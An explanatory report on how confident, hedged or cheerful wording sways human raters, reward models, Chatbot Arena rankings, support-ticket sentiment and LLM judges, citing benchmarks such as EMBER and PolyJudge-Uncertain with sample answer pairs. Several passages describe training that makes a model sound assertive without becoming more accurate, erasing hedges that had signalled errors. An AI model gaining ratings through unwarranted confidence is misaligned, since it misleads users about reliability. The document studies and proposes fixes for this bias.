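If raters prefer assertive answers, developers may accidentally teach their models that preference. The usual route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare or score a model's answers. The developer then trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Some developers use votes from chatbot users or verdicts from LLM judges in place of paid raters.

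A common type of reward model gives each answer a number, its reward, and assumes that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one 70% of the time when the tone is the same, and an assertive answer to a cautious one 60% of the time when both are right or both are wrong. Solving the equation gives a reward of about 0.85 for being right and 0.41 for being assertive. Being right is therefore worth about twice as much as being assertive, and raters would prefer a cautious right answer to an assertive wrong one 61% of the time.

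Training can nevertheless increase assertiveness more than accuracy, because tone is easier to change. A model that knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions cannot easily learn the other 30 from ratings of its style, but it can sound assertive on all 100, which raises the rating of each previously cautious answer by 0.41. Suppose the model had originally hedged exactly the 30 answers it got wrong. Its hedging would have separated wrong answers from right ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. After training, all the answers would sound alike and the AUROC would fall to 0.5, while ratings would rise and accuracy would stay the same.

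The problem gets worse when raters overlook mistakes in assertive answers, because being correct then adds less to the reward for those answers than for cautious ones, and confident errors are penalised less. This effect depends on raters not checking the answers. In the weight-guessing experiment, people who saw the true answers gave their lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. If raters of language models did the same, the reward model could learn to penalise unjustified confidence, and training could improve calibration.

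The evidence is strongest for the first step, from wording to ratings. In the experiment with hidden instructions, cautious answers were rated lowest for quality, and authoritative ones scored slightly above the normal answers. The tone experiment with moral scenarios supports the claim that confident wording makes people report fewer errors. Neither experiment reliably isolates how much a change in tone alone raises a quality rating, which is what a developer would most like to know.

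Evidence on reward models is less direct. Hosking and colleagues studied only the ratings and warn that reward models could add biases of their own. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Leng and colleagues for the claim that RLHF can reward confident rhetoric regardless of factual accuracy. A researcher could easily test a reward model for this bias by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in tone, as in the moral scenarios, and comparing the rewards.

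Hosking and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence for the last step, that training on the reward makes a model more assertive. They compared Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, and found that Llama's answers were more assertive at the same quality rating. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, since the models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. Cohere had also trained Command on human preference scores, though by another method. The comparison does not show whether either model became more assertive during training, or whether its accuracy stayed the same.

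Learning from ratings can also make a model more cautious. When asked about sloe gin without any hidden instruction, Llama warned that making it at home might not be legal everywhere and advised against trying without proper knowledge. Raters who value safety may reward such warnings even if they dislike doubt about facts. A model's overall level of hedging is therefore a poor measure of whether training has made it overconfident.

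Some of a model's overconfidence could come from an earlier stage of training. Rathi and colleagues mention a suggestion that models learn misleading associations between certainty and accuracy from online forums, where confident wording often appears in the questions and hedges in the answers. To separate this from the effect of ratings, a researcher could train two copies of the same model. Raters with no time to check facts would judge one copy's answers, and raters given verified answers would judge the other's. If rating bias is the cause, the first copy should become more assertive than the second without becoming more accurate.

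Better rating procedures might reduce the bias in the ratings themselves. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, people who went through the list of errors before giving an overall rating gave ratings that matched the errors more closely. But a checklist is not enough, because the crowdworkers who missed errors in authoritative texts also had one. The researchers suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be careful. Giving raters a reliable source alongside each answer would also help, since confidence had little effect on people who could see for free whether the advice was right.

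## Tone in chatbot votes and in customer support conversations

Companies often judge text by how ordinary users react to it, without checking the facts, so they could mistake tone for quality. For example, on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, a warm answer may win votes that its content does not deserve. In customer support, a manager may read a customer's polite messages as a sign that the customer got help.

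### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, which now calls itself Arena, types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. The method gives each language model a single number, its strength, and chooses the numbers that best fit all the votes:

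log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 is an even chance and 0.41 is a 60% chance. Reward models use an equivalent formula, except that they give a score to each answer instead of to a whole language model.

Strength in this sense includes anything that wins votes, from accuracy to attractive formatting. In 2024, the group that then ran the site tried to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added a term for style:

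log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + weight × difference in style

Each feature of style has its own weight. LMSYS used length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and measured the difference between two answers on each feature as a proportion of their total, (A − B) / (A + B). A difference of 20 words gives 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 words, but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 words, where a reader would hardly notice it. A program then estimates the weights and the models' strengths together. If long answers win more often than their models' strengths would predict, length gets a positive weight, and the estimated strength of models that write long answers falls.

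Length mattered far more than formatting, with a weight of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists. When LMSYS adjusted the rankings for both length and formatting, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

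### The effect of tone on votes

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emojis and tone. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five labels. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. The team instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was pleasant, which should keep it from confusing subject with mood, a problem with word lists. They do not report comparing the labels with human judgements.

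The table shows how often an answer with the tone in the row beat one with the tone in the column.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

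Very positive answers beat every other kind, winning 64% of the time against neutral answers and 78% of the time against negative ones. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users ask for rudeness, for instance by telling the chatbot to "roast" them, and then vote for a model that complies.

LMArena, as the site was then called, published sample answers with the analysis, and they suggest another explanation. The "very negative" sample responds to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It says bluntly, and correctly, that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. A neutral answer that accepted the premise should lose to it. The "negative" sample scolds the user for a redundant detail and then gets a riddle wrong, concluding that a girl whose three brothers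 each have two sisters has seven sisters, when she has one. The label therefore covers answers that differ in accuracy as well as tone, and a win rate cannot separate the two effects.

The win rates also mix the effect of tone with the effects of model strength and answer length. The regression is meant to control for these other effects, and its weights for tone are small.

| Feature | Weight with length and formatting included | Weight with only tone and emojis included |
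|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Number of emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

The advantage of a very positive tone shrank by about a third when the formula included length and formatting, so enthusiastic answers were probably also longer or more heavily formatted. Emojis made almost no difference once the formula included tone.

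These weights are hard to interpret because they refer to normalised differences. If the differences are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, the effect of changing an answer's tone depends on how often the two answers in a vote differ in tone. Suppose that exactly one of the two answers is very positive in 20% of votes, and exactly one is neutral in 40%. Changing a neutral answer to a very positive one would then raise its chance of beating an equally strong neutral rival from 50% to about 53%. If exactly one answer were very positive in only 5% of votes, the chance would rise to about 54%. Most of the 64% win rate therefore seems to come from differences other than tone.

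When Chen and colleagues adjusted the ranking for tone, emojis, length and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Tone may explain only a small part of this, since length has about eight times the weight of a very positive tone, but Meta had customised that version of Maverick to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena changed its policies as a result.

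### Whether tone misled the voters

Warm answers may win more votes because they tend to be better, so a positive weight for tone does not show that voters mistook warmth for quality. Suppose that cheerful answers are right 80% of the time and neutral answers 60% of the time, and that voters ignore tone and can always tell which answers are right. They choose the right answer when only one is right, and pick at random otherwise. The cheerful answer is the only right one in 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% of votes, and it wins all of those. Both answers are right or both are wrong in another 56%, and it wins half of those. It therefore wins 60% of all votes.

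The regression gives each model its own strength, so it would reduce this problem if the cheerful answers came mainly from stronger models. It cannot solve the problem if the same model is more cheerful when it knows the answer. The formula does not measure whether a particular answer is right, so it attributes the effect of correctness to tone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that positive sentiment may go with better answers for reasons they did not observe. LMSYS had made a similar point about length, since a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

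Tone is part of the quality of some answers. A person who asks for encouragement before an exam, or for a birthday message to a friend, would reasonably vote against a dry answer. For a question about the dose of a medicine, a cheerful tone adds little, and a vote for the more cheerful answer is more worrying if that answer is wrong. An adjustment that gives tone the same weight in all requests averages over these cases, so it can be unfair to a model that is warm only when users want it to be.

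The adjustment only estimates how the models would rank if tone made no difference to votes, assuming the estimated weights are right. This can be useful to someone who wants a model for technical work and does not care how friendly it is. To find out whether tone sways voters, a researcher would need an experiment like the one Park and colleagues ran on confident and hedged explanations. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. Even with such trials, researchers would need to compare the results with the correctness of the answers to tell a harmless preference from a serious mistake.

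### Style and sentiment on the current leaderboard

Chen and colleagues announced that sentiment control would soon come to every category of the leaderboard, but this does not seem to have happened. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, contains no entry that adds it. The dataset Arena released of its full leaderboard history has versions with and without style control for text, images, search and documents, but none with sentiment control. A set of 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released for research includes the length and formatting counts needed for style control, but its list of main fields includes no label for tone. The weights for style were fairly stable from April to July 2025.

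The effect of style on votes varies by setting. In August 2025, Arena noticed that the effect was different for models that search the web, and made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. The dataset has since included a style-controlled search ranking too. A weight for tone estimated from general chat might also be misleading if Arena applied it to search.

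Arena has used the same technique for other biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, which interrupts an ordinary chat to show answers from two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, so Arena added a term to the formula to correct for this. Position is much easier to correct for than tone, because an answer's position has no effect on its quality.

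Even a small bias can matter when the leading models are close together. Changing from a neutral to a very positive tone in the first example above adds about 0.10 to the log-odds of winning. If Arena's scores follow the usual Elo scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, this is about 18 points. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, based on 9.2 million votes, 15 points separated first place from fourth. This doesn't show that the leaders owe their places to tone, since the weights come from the models and voters of 2025. But a developer with a strong model could have good reason to make it friendlier before working on its accuracy.

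Users' votes also have effects beyond this leaderboard. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has ranked models since July 2026 with reward models based on millions of user preferences. A reward model could learn the voters' preference for warmth and apply it to answers that no person has compared.

### What customers' tone reveals about support

In customer support, companies usually analyse the tone of the customer's messages rather than the agent's replies, even though they want to judge the replies. A sentiment program labels the customer's messages as positive, neutral or negative, and a manager uses the labels to assess how well the agents did. The customer's tone is a substitute for a rating, but it may depend on the customer's manners, mood and original problem as well as on the agent's replies.

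Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, tested this substitute on 70,450 conversations between an online fundraising platform and its users, dating from November 2025 to April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled the sentiment of each customer's messages and, with a separate prompt, estimated the customer's satisfaction from the text on a scale from 1 to 5. Potteiger compared both results with the customers' own ratings on the same scale. Customers rated only 3,911 conversations (5.55%), giving 2,755 of them a 5 and 355 a 3 or lower, which the study counts as low.

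| | Sentiment | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the customer's rating | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Share of flagged conversations that had a low rating | 29% | 51% |
| Share of low-rated conversations flagged | 30% | 31% |

Conversations that sentiment flagged as negative were about three times as likely to have a low rating as rated conversations in general, 9% of which had one. But most of the flags were false alarms, and sentiment missed about 250 of the 355 low ratings. Estimated satisfaction produced far fewer false alarms but missed almost as many low ratings. A manager who used either measure to find unhappy customers would overlook around 70% of those who gave a low rating.

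Estimated satisfaction has a real advantage, but part of it comes from the study's design. Sentiment had only three levels, while the estimate used the same five-point scale as the ratings and so could match them more closely. To estimate satisfaction, the model also answered almost the same question as the customers. A five-level sentiment label would be a fairer comparison and might have done better.

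Potteiger also reports that estimated satisfaction matched customers' own judgement of whether the service was good or bad in 91% of cases, compared with 74% for sentiment. This comparison seems unreliable. A program that labelled every conversation good would also score 91%. The study's other figures imply that sentiment should score about 87%, so the 74% probably uses a different definition, perhaps one that counts neutral messages as failures to recognise good service.

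The study's claim that tone and estimated satisfaction disagree in 44% of conversations needs similar caution. About four fifths of these disagreements are neutral messages from customers with an estimated satisfaction of 4 or 5. A person can be satisfied with a refund without sounding pleased about it, so a neutral tone hardly contradicts a high score. Negative messages from apparently satisfied customers make up only about 8% of all conversations.

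### Polite customers and unsolved problems

The sentiment label fails most clearly when customers stay civil and then give the lowest rating. It was neutral in three such conversations. One customer wrote a few polite messages about a refund that would not go through and thanked the agent, but rated the conversation 1 and called the process "too convoluted". Another reported that the platform had taken a donation twice and described the response as "A definite run around". A third could not find the page for an auction and gave up.

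In these examples, neither the sentiment nor the text itself reliably showed whether the customer was satisfied. At least some of the complaints appear to be remarks that customers left with their ratings, which GPT-5.4 did not see, so it may have been right that the conversations themselves sounded neutral. The satisfaction estimate also failed, with scores of 4 for the first two customers and 3 for the third. A customer who says "ok, thanks" may be satisfied or may have given up, and even better software cannot always tell which.

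Negative wording can mislead in the opposite direction, because people usually contact support when something has gone wrong. Negative words about a failed payment, for example, may describe the reason for the conversation and not how well the agent handled it. About three quarters of the customers reported a specific problem, and most of those still seemed satisfied. Among customers with a high satisfaction estimate, the average rating was 4.65 for those who had reported a problem and 4.57 for those who had not.

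Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, found a similar pattern in about 10,000 surveys of baseball fans. Language models read each fan's comments and estimated the rating from 0 to 10 that the fan had given the game. The more capable models came within one point 83% to 86% of the time when the comments were clearly positive, but only 42% to 44% of the time when they mentioned problems. Most of the large errors were underestimates, because fans complained about queues or parking but still gave high ratings. A better prompt raised overall accuracy from 67% to 69%, but replacing GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.2 removed that gain. Hong and colleagues conclude that the comments lack some of the information needed to estimate the ratings.

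Both studies come from Dimension Labs, whose platform produces such estimates, so the company has an interest in showing that ordinary sentiment analysis is inadequate. Potteiger does report some results less favourable to the company's approach. Among health organisations, for example, sentiment matched the ratings slightly better than estimated satisfaction did. The results may also not apply to customers who left no rating. Negative messages occurred in at least 19% of all conversations but, judging by the reported figures, in only about 9% of the rated ones. Unhappy customers may have been less willing to leave a rating, in which case low satisfaction is more common overall than in the rated conversations.

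Customers' ratings measure satisfaction reasonably well, but they are a weaker measure of whether the agent's advice was right. A customer may give a 5 for friendly advice that later turns out to be wrong, or a 1 for a correct explanation of why a refund is impossible. The study also labelled the tone of the agents' messages but reports no comparison of that tone with the ratings. Such a comparison would be closer to the Arena analysis and would have the same weakness, since helpful agents may also be friendlier. A company that wants to know whether its support works could check some outcomes directly, such as whether the refund arrived or the customer had to write again about the same problem.

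## Hedged answers and language models used as judges

Paying people to rate answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge instead. In single-answer scoring, the judge decides whether one answer to a question is correct, often with a reference answer to compare it to. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. A judge that marks down hedged answers would make a cautious model look worse than it is.

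### The EMBER benchmark

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER to measure this penalty. For single-answer scoring, they took 2,000 answers to factual questions from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, which people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o then added a hedge to one copy of each answer and a booster to another, with instructions not to change the meaning. The hedges and boosters came from lists of the 20 of each that language models produce most often. The researchers checked the new versions by hand and edited about 2% of them.

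The pairwise comparison used 823 instructions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Each answer could be plain, hedged or boosted, which gives nine versions of each pair. The table shows the six answers for an instruction to convert 5 seconds to milliseconds. The boosted right answer and the hedged wrong one come from the paper, and the other four follow the same pattern.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
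|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 seconds is the same as 5,000 milliseconds. | 5 seconds is equal to 500 milliseconds. |
| Hedged | 5 seconds is the same as 5,000 milliseconds, but I'm not completely certain. | 5 seconds is equal to 500 milliseconds, but I'm not completely certain. |
| Boosted | 5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds. | 5 seconds is very confidently equal to 500 milliseconds. |

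Lee and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and two Meta models as judges. In single-answer scoring, the judges saw the reference answer and could reply only "Yes" or "No". The next table shows how many of GPT-4's correct answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
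| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Every judge accepted fewer right answers when those answers contained a hedge. The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured answers with markers, but this seems to be an error. The paper's main table swaps GPT-4-turbo's results for right and wrong answers, as the separate results for the two sets of questions show. The table above corrects the swap.

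Boosters also lowered acceptance slightly, so these judges did not simply favor confident wording. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 2.7% of the right answers when a booster was added and on 19.8% when a hedge was added, almost always from "Yes" to "No". It also rejected more of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged (88.6% compared with 82.1%), so hedges made it stricter in general. Hedging had a much smaller effect on New Bing's right answers, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance from 88.9% to 82.3%.

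Some of EMBER's hedges may do more than weaken a claim. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" makes up 10% of the hedges, "seems unlikely" 7% and "I don't know" 4%. A judge could reasonably treat an answer that includes "I don't know" as a refusal, even if the right name follows. Separate results for milder hedges, such as "it could be", would show how much of the penalty comes from expressed doubt alone.

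In the pairwise test, the judges had no reference answer. They saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first answer could not affect the averages. The table shows how often they chose the right answer.

| Judge | Both plain | Only the wrong answer hedged | Only the right answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 94.1% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 95.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 90.4% | 58.0% |
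| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 94.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 96.2% | 88.3% |

Hedging the right answer changed between 6% (GPT-4o) and 31% (Llama-3-8B) of the judges' verdicts. More capable judges were generally less affected, but not reliably so, since GPT-4o penalized hedging heavily when it scored single answers.

Hedging can have a larger effect when a judge compares two models. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, this fell to 22.8%. Both answers could be right in this test, so the judge often had less difference in content to consider. The test is also extreme, because only one model's answers contained hedges.

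Lee and colleagues conclude that people do not share the judges' bias. They gave nine people 100 answers each. Three people saw the plain versions, three the boosted and three the hedged. Accuracy was 87.3% for plain and boosted answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Unlike the crowdworkers who missed errors in authoritative texts, these people had the reference answer, so they had less reason to rely on tone.

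The human test is too small to rule out a modest bias. A rough 95% interval for the effect of hedging runs from about 5 points worse to 5 points better. Combining right and wrong answers also hides some of the bias, because a rater who rejects hedged answers more often loses accuracy on the right ones but gains it on the wrong ones. On GPT-4's answers, hedges lower GPT-4o's combined accuracy by about 15 points and Llama-3-70B's by only about 1. People are probably less biased than GPT-4o, but they may be no less biased than Llama-3-70B.

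### Repaired templates in PolyJudge-Uncertain

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, expected to find a similar penalty in other languages. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, contains 5,120 short answers to 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer has an assertive and a hedged version. The assertive version just states the answer, like a plain answer in EMBER, while the hedged version adds a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o.

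A pilot with 80 answers to five questions seemed to confirm the penalty. The judge accepted 19 of 20 right answers (95%) when they were assertive and 12 of 20 (60%) when they were hedged. But when Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread the answers. They rewrote the templates in simpler language and added automatic checks.

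In the full benchmark, the judge accepted 99.8% of correct assertive answers and 99.9% of correct hedged ones. It made ten errors in 5,120 verdicts, seven of them because the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon. Faulty templates probably explain much of the pilot's penalty, but the full benchmark also had many more questions. Running the old templates on all 320 questions would show how much of the change came from repairing them.

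The judge still favoured assertive wording when it compared two answers. It saw the reference answer and could declare a tie.

| Answers compared | Assertive answer won | Hedged answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Datta and Baitalik call confidence a "tie-breaker" because it decided the result when both answers were right but almost never made a wrong answer beat a right one. The judge was allowed to call a tie, and did so in 89% of the pairs with two wrong answers. It apparently treated a direct answer as more correct than a hedged one with the same content. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the direct answer may have looked more like the short reference. They had no human raters, so it is unclear whether people would have made the same choice.

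When two models are both usually right, a judge's preference for unhedged answers can decide which one wins. Suppose a cautious model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and hedges every answer, while a blunt model answers 80 correctly and never hedges. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 72 questions, only the cautious model on 18, only the blunt model on 8 and neither on 2. A judge that prefers the blunt answer whenever both are right would give the blunt model 80 wins and the cautious model 18. Single-answer scoring would correctly put the cautious model ahead, by 90 to 80.

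### Whether the two benchmarks conflict

Several differences between the benchmarks could explain why their results for single-answer scoring seem to conflict. EMBER has no main results for GPT-4o-mini, the only judge in PolyJudge-Uncertain. EMBER's answers are also harder to judge. For example, when the question is when jelly beans became associated with Easter, "the early 20th century" counts as right although the reference says the 1930s. A hedge could easily change a judge's verdict on such a loose match, whereas PolyJudge-Uncertain's answers are short and match the reference closely or not at all.

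The hedges also differ, since "I cannot provide a definitive answer" expresses much more doubt than "I think". Poor templates could also have affected EMBER, even though it is in English. Few people would write "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", so a judge may have been reacting to the awkward wording. The researchers' manual checks reduce this concern, but Datta and Baitalik's experience shows how much a benchmark's construction can matter. Running the same judge on each benchmark's answers with the other benchmark's hedges would separate these explanations.

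The pairwise results are easier to reconcile. When exactly one answer was right, the stronger judges in both benchmarks usually chose it even if it was hedged. When both could be right, hedging had a much larger effect. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, hedging the right answer led to a drop of 16.5 points in the EMBER pairs, while hedging one model's answers led to a drop of 36 points for that model in the contest between models.

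### When a hedge deserves a penalty

A fair judge should sometimes prefer the unhedged answer. If someone asks how many milliseconds are in 5 seconds, "5,000" is more useful than "5,000, but I'm not completely certain". But if the writer is guessing, the hedge gives the reader a reason to check. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose this order for a judge that can do the task, from best to worst:

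plain right answer, hedged right answer, hedged wrong answer, plain wrong answer

By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was right to favour assertive answers when both answers were correct, if usefulness counts as well as correctness. When both were wrong, it should have favoured the hedged answer, but it rated most of those pairs as ties. In the rest, it chose the assertive answer 116 times and the hedged answer 30 times.

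The sizes of the gaps matter as well as the order. Suppose a judge gives a plain right answer 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.9, a hedged wrong answer 0.3 and a plain wrong answer 0. A model that is right with probability p can then expect:

plain answer: p

hedged answer: 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

The two are equal at p = 0.75, so hedging improves the expected score when the model is less than 75% sure. A developer could move this threshold by changing the scores, for instance to encourage more caution in medical answers. When GPT-4o judges GPT-4's answers in EMBER, hedging never helps, because it lowers the chance of acceptance whether the answer is right or wrong.

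Even a good scoring rule cannot show whether a single hedge was honest. A model should hedge a guess even if the guess turns out to be right, but comparing the answer with a reference shows only that it is right. A developer would need to check over many answers whether the model hedges more when it is wrong.

Penalising hedges is easier to justify when a judge has no reference, since hedges can be evidence of error, which a judge with a reference should not need. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' own hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. The hedges in EMBER's pairs were not evidence of error, because the researchers had added them regardless of correctness, but the judges could not detect this.

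The value of a hedge to people who use the answers depends on where it appears. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers placed hedges only on an AI system's wrong answers. People's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for right answers. When the system placed its own hedges, 69% of them were on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of right answers that the system had hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. The experiment was too small to establish the effects of the system's own hedges, but the results suggest that badly placed hedges could lead people to reject right answers.

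Judges may also disagree about the value of caution even when they recognise it. In one comparison from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters agreed on which answer was more hedged and which was more direct, but they preferred the direct one only 5 to 2. Twenty-one LLM judges also preferred it, 13 to 8. A developer who wants consistent verdicts therefore has to specify how much weight caution should get in the task.

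### Newer judges and attempts to remove the bias

The judges tested in EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain are now old. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges, including some newer ones, on 351 pairs of answers that people had already ranked. They made the better answer in each pair less assertive and the worse one more assertive. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reversed 5.9% of its correct verdicts, OpenAI's o4-mini 10.3% and GPT-3.5-turbo 35.3%. Four models trained specifically as judges did worse than two general models of similar size, reversing between 26% and 68% of their correct verdicts, compared with 18% and 23% for the general models.

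These rates are approximate. They may include a few close verdicts that any rewriting could have changed, whatever its tone. They may also understate the effect of tone, because Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which another LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human ranking. This removed pairs whose meaning had changed, but probably also some of those most likely to mislead a judge.

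Recent models judge well when one answer is clearly false. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, paired hedged right answers with assertive wrong ones, using 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. To reduce bias, they tried warning the judge not to favour confident language or penalise phrases such as "I think". They also tried self-critique, in which the judge examined its first verdict for bias and then decided again. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

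| Judge | Standard prompt | With warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

Both remedies roughly halved the errors of the two weaker judges, but the test cannot show that they removed a bias. The right answer was always meant to be the hedged one, so a judge that always chose the hedged answer would score 100%. To detect such overcorrection, Yin and colleagues would need to add pairs with an assertive right answer and a hedged wrong one. They also do not report accuracy on the original pairs, so some errors may reflect a lack of knowledge. Their printed example of a "hedged" answer contains no hedge, which suggests that some pairs tested only the effect of boosters.

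The wording of a warning may matter. Lee and colleagues told Llama-3-70B that epistemic markers "may be deceiving", which could make a judge more suspicious of hedges. With this warning, its acceptance rate for GPT-4's right answers fell by 4.3 points when they were hedged, compared with 3.0 points under the original prompt. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 13.6 points. In pairwise comparison, however, step-by-step reasoning raised the rate at which the judge chose a hedged right answer over a plain wrong one from 72.0% to 87.1%.

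Confidence may have more influence when a judge has to give a score and there is no single right answer. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 126 research papers, each rewritten in a high-confidence and a low-confidence style. The model gave the two versions significantly different scores, and the difference remained large under three shorter prompts. Those prompts contained no warning about style, so a warning might still help.

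Reward models need a different remedy, because they output a score without following written instructions. Fein and colleagues tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, whereas Fein and colleagues propose the opposite order. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

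Their remedy changes the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. They averaged these states over hedged answers and over plain answers, and the difference between the averages gave a direction associated with hedging. They then removed that direction from the state for each new answer:

new state = old state − (old state · direction) × direction

The dot is the dot product, which measures how far the state points in the hedging direction, a vector of length 1. This adjustment reduced the bias in all five models without retraining. Afterwards, a model preferred plain answers to hedged ones when it could rank the plain answers correctly, and hedged ones when it ranked those answers wrongly. This is close to what a developer would want, which is to penalise unnecessary hedges and reward hedges on difficult questions.

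*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can push training towards another, and notes that models can write longer answers when they are unsure. If a developer removed the penalty for hedging from a reward model that also favoured length, a model trained on its scores might learn to add long passages of unwarranted doubt to right answers. The developer could catch this by measuring, after training, how often the model hedges its right answers and how often it hedges its wrong ones.

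## Hedges that models write without being asked

Few people ask a chatbot how sure it is, so most of the hedges people see are unprompted. These hedges are useful if they tend to appear on wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested whether they do, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

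Each model received 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without the main person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of was reduced to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models were instructed to answer accurately and concisely, with no mention of confidence. Two of the researchers divided the answers between them and marked each as right or wrong, and as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). Replies that only asked for the missing information, or declined to answer, counted as neither right nor wrong.

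### How much a hedge reveals

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 128 | 390 | 518 |
| Right | 72 | 579 | 651 |
| Total | 200 | 969 | 1,169 |

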